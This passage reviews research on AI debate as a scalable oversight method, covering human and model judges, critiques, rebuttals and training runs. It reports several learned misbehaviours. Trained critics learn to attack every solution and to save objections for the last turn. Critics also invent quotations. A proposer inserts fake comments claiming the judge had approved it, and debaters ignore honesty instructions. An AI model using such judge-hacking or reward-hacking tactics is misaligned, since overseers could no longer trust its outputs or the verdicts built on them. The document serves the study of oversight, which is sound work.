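Judges got about 24 human debates and 25 human consultancies wrong, so the error percentages are based on small numbers. A mistake could have several causes. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 29%, a false intuition misled the judge. In a third of the mistaken debates, the judge stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could challenge their new reasoning.

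The researchers think they could prevent many of these errors by requiring an extra round, training judges further and using stronger debaters. The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. But in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023), one of the study's authors, thought that after many months of intensive work there might be few easy ways left to raise accuracy on this test.

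If the debaters were more skilled, the dishonest ones would be too. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed good strategies or given up too easily, which would make debate look more reliable than it is. In one randomly chosen transcript, the debater with the wrong answer stopped arguing and asked the judge for a vote because it would make them happy.

One debate shows how a norm against lying can produce a wrong verdict. In the 2018 proposal, judges would automatically rule against a debater caught in a lie. The NYU judges were not told to do this but usually did. In a debate about *Stalemate in Space*, the debater with the right answer falsely said that another woman had killed the heroine's father. The opponent challenged this, and the judge ended up 99% confident in the wrong answer. A tournament judge could reasonably punish a debater for lying,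 but for oversight this was a failure, because the judge rejected a correct answer over a lie about a different point.

Unlike the OpenAI team, Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments a significant problem. Their questions were easier to settle with direct evidence, and human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. They warn that debate may work less well for knowledge that a few quotations can't convey, such as an expert's intuition built from many cases.

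In *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), a talk reviewing this research, Michael, the lead author, took the result as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models argue well enough, but stressed that it came from a single kind of task and that Google DeepMind had not found a benefit on questions without a hidden text. Later results without a hidden text are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments of this kind, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who simply answered the question. But in the paper's own experiment, on little-known topics in science and technology, debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker AI judges had no comparable gain in most settings.

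## Model experiments without training: speaking order, sides and rebuttals

When models debate instead of people, researchers can run the same question many times and change one rule at a time, which lets them test conventions that the NYU experiments could not separate. Most of the models had no training in debate. The researchers gave them instructions on how to argue and sometimes chose the best of several attempts.

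### Selecting the most persuasive argument

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, used the same reading test as the NYU experiments and again hid the story from the judge. The debaters were two copies of the same model. They debated for three rounds, making simultaneous statements of up to 150 words in each, and a consultant had twice as much space.

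To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument. Another model, which had not read the story, estimated how likely each version was to convince a judge, and only the highest-rated one entered the debate. This method doesn't require an answer key, so an overseer could use it on questions that nobody can answer yet.

| Judge | Accuracy with no help | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
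|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. In debate, persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more, whereas in consultancy, selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more. The NYU researchers had seen signs of this pattern, but their samples were too small to confirm it.

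Khan and colleagues also tried to pass on human debating skill. They trained a smaller model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to imitate arguments from the NYU debates, where most of the debaters had experience in competitive debate. It became more persuasive but still ranked below Claude 2.0, which had no such training. Showing a model eight past debates with the winners marked helped only slightly, and showing it 32 made it worse than showing it none. Choosing the best of eight attempts worked much better. This test of imitation was limited, partly because the trained model could only handle short or shortened texts.

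The human judges' reasoning did not carry over well either. A model judge improved when trained on NYU transcripts labelled with the right answers, but got worse when trained to imitate the human judges' written reasoning.

In one of the study's side experiments, debaters wrote 100, 200 or 300 words, and the model judge favoured the longer arguments, which reproduced an incentive behind spreading. Khan and colleagues therefore asked for about 100 words and rejected arguments outside a fixed range. Model judges were more accurate when they saw only quotations than when they saw quotations and arguments, because the arguments helped the debater with the wrong answer.

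The main result depended heavily on the hidden story. On nine of ten tasks without a hidden text, GPT-4 was less accurate when it both debated and judged than when it answered directly. Claude 2 also gained nothing from judging debates between copies of the stronger GPT-4.

### Assigned and chosen sides

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine tasks. Three had an article that only the debaters could read. The others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

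With assigned sides, debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. On text questions without a hidden article, one of the two middling judges improved slightly with debate, and the other showed no significant change. The weakest judge did better alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

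The comparison with consultancy favors debate because the researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer half of the time. A judge that believes everything it hears will then be right 50% of the time. If the consultant instead chooses the answer it thinks is correct, the same judge will be right as often as the consultant is. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly about 84% of the time on the text questions without a hidden article.

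An overseer might still want to know what happens with an assigned consultant. Kenton and colleagues describe this setup as a worst case for training on human feedback, in which people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and may reward either. Ordinary use of AI is different because a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

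Kenton and colleagues therefore compared two open formats. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen itself. In open debate, one debater does the same, and an opponent has to defend the other answer. The researchers reused their earlier debates, selecting those in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice.

Open debate did not make judges more accurate overall than open consultancy did. When the article was hidden from them, judges did better in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, and the weaker judges did worse in debate. Judges in open debate were much better at noticing when the model had chosen a wrong answer, but they also rejected more of its right answers.

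How these errors balance depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 84% of the time, losing five percentage points of accuracy on its right answers cancels out a gain of 26 points on its wrong ones. An overseer might still accept that trade in training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

Some right answers were probably rejected because the opponent was forced to disagree. A student who has to oppose a sound resolution still gets useful practice, but an AI critic that has to oppose a correct answer must invent objections. Later experiments let the critic agree.

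### The second speaker's advantage

In a sequential debate, one debater writes first in each round and the other replies, so the second debater has the last-mover advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. Four models debated each other, each debater made three statements of up to about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged.

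Each of the six pairs of models held 290 sequential debates, so the second speaker should have won about 145 if order made no difference. In five pairs, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. o3 won 76% of those debates, which probably left fewer close contests for speaking order to decide. The second opposition team had a similar advantage with human judges at the HWS tournament.

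Kenton and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in judge accuracy between sequential and simultaneous turns. Both findings can be true, because a bias towards the second speaker helps whichever answer that speaker defends, right or wrong. Suppose a judge would normally be right 70% of the time, and speaking second adds ten percentage points to a debater's chance of winning. The judge will be right 80% of the time when the honest debater speaks second and 60% of the time when it speaks first. If the order is random, the average is still 70%. But some verdicts will depend on who spoke last, so a model in training would sometimes be rewarded for speaking second instead of for making a better argument.

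Speaking order may also have more influence on questions where neither side can prove its case. Carro and colleagues used moral dilemmas, which have no answer key, so they could measure which side won but not whether the judge was right.

Simultaneous turns, which Khan and colleagues used throughout, avoid the second speaker's advantage. Some model judges also favour whichever answer appears in a particular position. With simultaneous turns, researchers can check for this bias by swapping the two statements and asking for a second verdict. In a sequential debate, the swap would put a reply before the statement it answers.

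Khan and colleagues judged every debate in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the order was swapped, and was more than 98% confident both times. Kenton and colleagues also found position biases, but judging in both orders did not significantly change average accuracy. They concluded that researchers could randomise the order instead of collecting twice as many verdicts. Randomising is enough to compare protocols, but an overseer who relies on a single verdict would still want to know whether swapping the order would change it.

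Simultaneous turns don't solve the problem of late arguments. In the final round, each debater can make a new point that the other cannot answer. This is fair to the debaters, but the judge still has to assess two unanswered claims.

Carro and colleagues also studied how models choose sides. Before the debates, they asked each model for its view on every question. They then described a judge who would probably disagree with that view and asked the model to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would probably prefer, but they were more persuasive in the debates when they defended their original view.

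This complicates the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater assigned to a wrong answer isn't lying if it believes the answer, and may defend it as well as an honest debater would. The arguments that seemed better also weren't the more persuasive ones. When another model compared individual arguments, it generally rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

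### Removing the rebuttals

Half of the speeches in a policy debate are rebuttals. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how much rebuttals add to checking a stronger model's work. Elasky is the former Lincoln-Douglas competitor who said that few of that format's rules survive in practice.

Their protocol gives the debaters unequal roles:

1. The proposer writes a solution to a problem.
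2. The critic reads it, decides whether it is correct and explains why.
3. The proposer and critic write two rounds of simultaneous rebuttals.
4. The judge decides whether the solution is correct.

The judge can see the whole problem and the proposed solution. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer explains and defends its own solution, with no critic. Nobody has to defend an answer they believe is false, which avoids the main weakness of assigned consultancy.

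The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of about 0.38. The gains below are in points, each equal to 0.01 of macro-F1. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

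| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

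The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, so the range for the three successful pairings is about 7 to 16 points. The improvement in these pairings came mainly from judges approving 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. The share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed.

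Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two of five pairings where debate did not help, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had little to learn from the critic. The critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

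A stronger judge, the same model that had written the arguments, also evaluated the larger Qwen debates. Its macro-F1 after debate was 0.837, almost the same as the smaller judge's 0.833. But after consultancy it scored 0.805, compared with the smaller judge's 0.692, so debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to about three. The stronger judge could already find most of the errors that the critic would have pointed out.

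The judge also has to check the criticisms. Judges in the two unsuccessful pairings often summarised the criticism instead of working through the problem, and they checked less once a critic was involved. A competitive debate judge who records every argument on the flow but tests none of them would have the same weakness.

Five pairings are too few to establish these conditions as a general rule, and both were absent in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. Checking also did not guarantee that the judge was independent of the critic. In a later analysis, the smaller Qwen3.5 judge's recall, the share of solutions it labeled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop may be because critics make mistakes on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often just accepted the critic's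 opinion.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in the three successful pairings. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first assessment reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. A single independent critique may therefore be enough to check an answer once, and it takes less compute than a full debate. The debaters were untrained, however, and rebuttals might be more useful after training, when debaters have learned to exploit the judge.

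It is also consistent with earlier experiments. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. In the hidden-story debates, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and a weaker judge became less accurate as the debate continued. However, the comparison with a tournament is inexact because the critic in these experiments had read the solution before making its first statement, so that statement served partly as a rebuttal.

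*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added results for competition mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 for the three pairings tested. "Solution only" means the judge saw the proposed solution without further defence or criticism.

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Full consultancy | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
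| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Full debate beat full consultancy in all three pairings, although the difference was not significant for the weakest pair. But full consultancy was a poor baseline, because judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution than after seeing the solution alone. Compared with showing judges only the solution, debate clearly helped only the larger Qwen pair. The gpt-oss judge scored about the same with or without the debate. The weakest judge scored five points lower after a full debate, and a first critique made no difference.

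A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections in the comments. One was that macro-F1 can favour debate because debate makes judges approve fewer solutions, even if their verdicts are no better. Elasky and colleagues replied with figures for ordinary accuracy. Compared with full consultancy, debate raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points for both puzzle pairings and by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on programming. In mathematics, the gains were 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pair and 5.0 for gpt-oss. The other three differences were not significant. The gains in accuracy are therefore real but often smaller than the gains in macro-F1.

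The other objection was that a critic who is free to agree is just a helper for the judge, so the experiment doesn't test adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format is not adversarial. The experiment is good evidence that independent criticism can help a judge, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a capable debater tries to get a wrong answer approved.

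### Resolving the disagreement instead

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by removing the contest. Its protocol borrows from mediation, where a third party helps people settle a dispute instead of deciding who has won.

Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, they exchange arguments for up to five turns. On each turn, a model does the following:

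1. It identifies the crux, meaning the disputed fact or step that the disagreement depends on.
2. It reconsiders how likely each answer is to be correct.
3. It keeps its answer or adopts the other model's.
4. It writes an argument for its current answer.

The exchange ends when the models agree or run out of turns, and a weaker model then reads the transcript and decides. In the debate version, the models must defend their original answers throughout, much as competitive debaters do with their assigned side.

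Jiang and colleagues tested the protocol on difficult multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. They used two pairs of advisers, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The combinations of benchmark, adviser pair and judge gave 12 conditions. They kept only questions where the advisers disagreed and one of them was right.

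Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 conditions, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. Debate led in the other two, but not significantly.

| Method | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

In every case, exactly one of the two original answers was right, so choosing between them at random would give 50% accuracy. After debate, these judges did no better than that on average. They did better with two separate explanations than with a debate between the same models, so the adversarial exchange seems to have confused them.

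But the judge contributed very little to disagreement resolution. The advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the final accuracy was almost entirely the advisers' own. Always trusting the better adviser in each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy, slightly more than disagreement resolution. However, an overseer might not know which adviser is better. Disagreement resolution also still beat debate in 11 of 12 conditions when the researchers balanced the questions so that each adviser started out right about half the time.

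If the judge accepts any consensus, it cannot catch a mistake that both advisers end up making. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it happened on about 40% of the questions, even though one of the models had started with the right answer. On the hardest benchmark, judges were right less than 40% of the time after this pair discussed the question, compared with 57% to 58% when they read the two models' independent explanations. In that case, if the models had been required to keep their original answers, the judge would at least have seen the right one.

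Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate also depended on a weak judge. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, it led by an average of 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges, but debate led by about three points with the stronger ones. This may be because a judge that can follow the arguments benefits more from a sustained disagreement than from a consensus.

The most important limit for oversight is that Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers are generally honest and follow their instructions. They say a dishonest model would undermine debate and disagreement resolution to a similar degree, but did not test this. Debate at least gives the other model a reason to keep objecting to a false answer, whereas a collaborative adviser may be persuaded to accept it.

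## Model experiments under optimisation: what debaters learn in order to win

Losing a debate does not change how a model argues the next one unless the model is trained on the result. Reinforcement learning turns the judge's verdict into a number, called the reward, and adjusts the model so that arguments like the highly rewarded ones become more likely.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), the judge is also a model. The proposer writes a solution, the critic attacks it, and the researchers ask the judge eight separate times whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

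If the critic tries a different attack on the same solution and only five verdicts favour the proposer, the critic receives 0.375. It would have lost a majority vote both times, but the second attack earned more, so training makes attacks of that kind more likely. The reward doesn't depend on the correct answer to the problem. The second attack may have explained a real error more clearly, or it may just have been more forceful.

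In a shorter account, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training they would use only the proposer's first answer, as in the 2018 proposal. They therefore care most about whether the proposer's solutions become more accurate, and would even accept a critic that lies as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. Most of the experiments without training instead measured whether a debate helped the judge reach the right verdict.

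### Debaters that learned to quote

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues at NYU reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from training debaters. They used the reading test from NYU's human debates, hid the story from the judge and assigned each debater a side. Two copies of a small model, Llama3-8B, each made two statements in simultaneous turns. At each turn, the model in training wrote two versions of its statement, and the researchers continued the debate from both to see which left the judge more confident in the model's side. They then trained the model to prefer the more convincing version.

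Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions and used 96% more quoted words than the version that had only imitated earlier debates, which won 31%. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but judges became no more accurate. By the end of training, 98% of the quotations in a consultant's second statement had already appeared in its first.

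The debaters' methods also worked on GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained with. Across stages of training, their win rates with GPT-4o and with the original judge had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the original judge's particular weaknesses.

Rebuttal contributed little to these results. The judge was right 77% of the time in debate and 75% of the time after reading statements from two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. The judge was also as accurate in debates with one statement per side as in debates with two. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a well-supported one, so a debater gains less from making it, even if the opponent never answers it.

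### Critics that attacked at the end

In a project published in July 2026, debaters trained on MATH, a collection of competition problems, learned much less welcome behaviour. The proposer and critic were both copies of Qwen3-30B. In the two-turn version, the proposer gave a solution and the critic responded. The four-turn version added a reply from the proposer and a second response from the critic, so the critic had the last word in both versions.

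The researchers used a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, and a strong one, the same Qwen model that was debating. For comparison, they trained one proposer without a critic, using only the judge's verdicts, and another using the correct answers.

Solutions to new problems became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, both debate versions did better than training without a critic but worse than training on the correct answers. With the strong judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could recognise almost all the correct solutions from the start.

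But in the four-turn version, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The strong judge followed the same trend more gradually. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language.

In the four-turn debates, rewarding the critic for winning also taught it to hold back its criticism until its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. It first agreed that the solution looked correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut, and then declared the same solution wrong. Competitive debate restricts new arguments in rebuttals to prevent this tactic.

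The researchers blame two features of the protocol. The critic was rewarded for getting solutions rejected, so it gained nothing by being honest about a correct one, and it had a last-mover advantage. Former competitors have proposed rules against late attacks, but a ban on new arguments would not give the critic a reason to be honest in its first turn.

Solutions could improve while the judge got worse because training depends on the difference in reward between good and bad solutions. Suppose a critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of incorrect ones. Correct solutions still earn an average reward of 0.20, compared with 0.05 for incorrect ones, so training continues to favour them until the critic can get both kinds rejected equally often.

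The researchers suggest that developers might tolerate a dishonest critic for this reason. That might be acceptable if developers want only a better proposer, but an overseer who wants to rely on the judge's verdicts could not use this system. The results are also preliminary, because they come from one training run of each kind and the researchers put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the proposer without a critic.

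### Choosing the best of many attempts

In self-play, the proposer and critic change together, so it is hard to tell which caused an improvement. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used selection instead of training to vary the pressure on each side separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. These came to about 52,500 responses and cost around $500 per question. A weaker judge estimated the probability that the solution was correct after each exchange.

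In the version without rebuttals, selection works backwards from the end of the debate:

1. For each solution, draw several critiques at random and keep the one that lowers the judge's estimate most.
2. Give the solution a score equal to the estimate that remains, averaged over many such draws.
3. Draw several solutions at random and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Check whether that solution is actually correct.

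Drawing more samples puts more pressure on a debater to win. If the researchers draw one solution from the 50, they have a 2% chance of drawing the highest-scoring one. If they draw ten, putting each back before the next draw, the chance of drawing it at least once is 1 − (49/50)<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%.

The main experiment used 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong. They were competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier version of the puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used), and problems requiring formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

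Without a critic, stronger selection raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points but produced judge hacking on the programming problems. The selected programming solutions were more likely to convince the judge but less likely to be correct.

| Domain | Adding a critique | Adding a rebuttal | Debate compared with giving the proposer more time to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | More accurate solutions and less judge hacking | More accurate solutions | Debate did better |
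| Grid puzzles | Generally more accurate solutions | More accurate solutions | Debate did better |
| Lean proofs | More accurate solutions and less judge hacking | Less accurate solutions, although the proposer won more often | More thinking did better |

The last comparison matters because critiques and rebuttals take extra computing power, which the proposer could have used for its own solution. On the Lean problems, the rebuttal seems to have helped the proposer defend faulty proofs.

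In all three domains, strengthening the critic by having it use the most damaging of ten critiques, rather than a random one, made almost no difference to how accurate the solutions were. The results were too uncertain for Arcadia Alignment to tell whether the extra pressure on critics was useful, unnecessary or harmful. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's estimates over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, whereas picking the harshest critique added very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit may therefore come from hearing several critiques rather than from facing a determined opponent.

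Results varied more between individual questions. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems, often because they gave a specific input on which the program failed. In one problem, the program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. The smallest network that exposes the error has a centre, where the walk starts, and two end points. The program's formula wrongly gives six moves for this network.

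One critique also gave an answer of six and therefore found no error in this case. The judge still thought the solution was 59% likely to be correct. A second critique gave an answer of four, and the judge's estimate fell to almost zero. The right answer is five, because it takes one move to reach the first end point and an average of four more to reach the other. The second critique was right that the formula failed, but its own answer was also wrong. It won by giving the judge a definite number, which is persuasive even when it is wrong.

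Selection is also a limited substitute for training because it chooses the best attempts at each question separately, so it cannot show whether a model would learn a trick that works on every question. The debaters also could not reason in private, so critics often listed several supposed errors before they found a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust them.

### A critic that kept the judge accurate

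DeepMind's training runs gave the strongest evidence for debate. Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The same model played both proposer and critic. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was kept fixed during training. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The proposer started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

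The main baseline was a proposer trained without a critic on the same judge's verdicts. The researchers also trained a proposer on the correct answers, to estimate the best result they could expect.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdicts, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed 45% of the gap between the other two methods (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). This is a modest improvement, and the evidence for it is weaker than the reported 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak suggests. The calculation treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result look too certain. It also combined three runs without a critic and four runs with a critic.

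Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising after the peak while its accuracy fell, whereas with a critic its accuracy levelled off. This is the more important difference because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

The researchers measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions. It is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient declined steadily during training without a critic but remained stable for much longer with one.

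The proposer without a critic learned to fake approval by writing comments in its solutions as if the judge or an opponent had already checked them and found no errors. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. As the judge checked less and less, its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, a colleague knows only that the eighth letter has been typed. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer treated the ninth letter as always typed first after lunch and answered 128. It then added several made-up comments from the judge and critic praising the answer, and the real judge accepted it. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have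 typed the ninth letter before lunch or may receive it partway through the afternoon.

The proposer trained with a critic did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes claimed a problem was flawed. The critic often won by pointing out steps that really were missing. In one debate, the proposer calculated a lower limit for a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that it could not, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

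### Why the critic needed a word limit

DeepMind got these results only after restricting the critic. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks until it won on almost every problem. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. If the critic wins every vote, correct and incorrect solutions both earn zero, so the reward does not favour correct ones.

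The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes. It can choose whichever objection seems most likely to work, while the proposer has to prepare for all of them. The judge also tended to favour longer arguments, so the critic could win by adding words. Policy debaters learned a similar tactic called spreading, in which they speak very fast to fit more into their allotted time.

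Kenton and colleagues limited the text the critic could show the judge to 50, 100 or 150 words, and reduced the critic's reward if it exceeded the limit. Even 150 words take only about a minute to read aloud. The critic could still reason privately at any length, and the limit didn't apply to the proposer's solution. Accuracy followed a similar course at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used more bold text and occasionally dominated the debate.

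The limit may leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle mistake. A false accusation often fits into one sentence, whereas a judge may need several steps to understand why a plausible argument fails. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the judge could therefore miss errors the critic has found. They would prefer different rules or better instructions for the judge, but have not yet shown that either can replace the limit.

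### Instructions that training overrode

The word limit worked because it changed the reward, but telling the critic to be fair did not work. DeepMind's standard instructions described the critic as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that affected the final answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it complained about small ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. A critic instructed to find the best evidence against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

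In another experiment, the researchers told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer, and it eventually abandoned that instruction too. Its accuracy started much lower than that of a proposer with normal instructions but reached a similar peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The researchers call this a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that has only been told to.

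When the judge was weak, training did not correct a critic instructed to be dishonest. The critic kept inventing errors that the judge believed. This fits the incentives, because the critic could earn a high reward without being right. A code of ethics like the one in Texas school debate would have the same problem if an AI debater could break it and still win.

Rewarding the critic for honesty may also be difficult. Kenton and colleagues gave a critic access to the correct answers and trained it in two ways. When they rewarded it for deciding whether a solution was correct, it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a useful signal, or it may have changed its initial verdict too rarely.

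The judge's task added to the difficulty, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. Even after the critic had exposed an error, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. This removes some of the advantage debate is supposed to provide.

### When a rebuttal helped

DeepMind also tested whether to let the proposer answer the critic. Preliminary experiments with the standard judge showed no advantage, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found without training. DeepMind then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words.

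The rebuttal now helped the weakened judge, which remained most reliable when the proposer could reply, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with no critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order, and with a rebuttal it nearly matched the accuracy the standard judge had achieved with a critique alone.

The weakened judge had been easy to bluff, and the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and to claim that the proposer had misread the problem. A rebuttal let the proposer point out these tactics. In one debate, the critic vaguely told the judge to re-examine a calculation, the proposer explained why it was correct, and the judge accepted the solution. But the proposer also learned to write in capital letters and accuse the critic of bad conduct. The judge made better decisions even though the debaters' arguments had become cruder.

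A judge that can work through the problem has less need for the proposer to defend its solution. This may also explain why rebuttals helped in two of Arcadia Alignment's domains, where the judge had to answer with a single word. But letting that judge reason before answering made little difference on the programming problems, so its ability to reason is probably only part of the explanation.

### Why one project found more judge hacking and another found less

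The MATH project and DeepMind both trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a model as judge. Their main findings seem to conflict, but the designs differed in several ways.

| | MATH project | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Mostly within the model's ability at the start | Hard enough to leave much room for improvement |
| Debater | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
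| Critic's turns | One or two | One |
| Length limit for each critique | 768 tokens, or roughly 575 words | 50 to 150 words |
| Proposer's accuracy | Improved | Improved, then remained stable |
| Judge's performance | Declined as the critic learned to attack correct solutions | Remained stable for much longer than without a critic |

The word limit is probably the most important difference, because DeepMind's critic also hacked the judge when it had no limit. Kenton and colleagues say such hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless researchers restrict the debaters. Both projects therefore identified the same danger, and DeepMind then found a restriction that reduced it.

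The difficulty of the problems may matter too. An honest critic can win only when the solution is wrong, which is 5% of debates if 95% of solutions are correct and 30% if 70% are. To win more, it has to attack correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems before training began, both as a solver and as a critic, so it had much less to gain from finding real errors.

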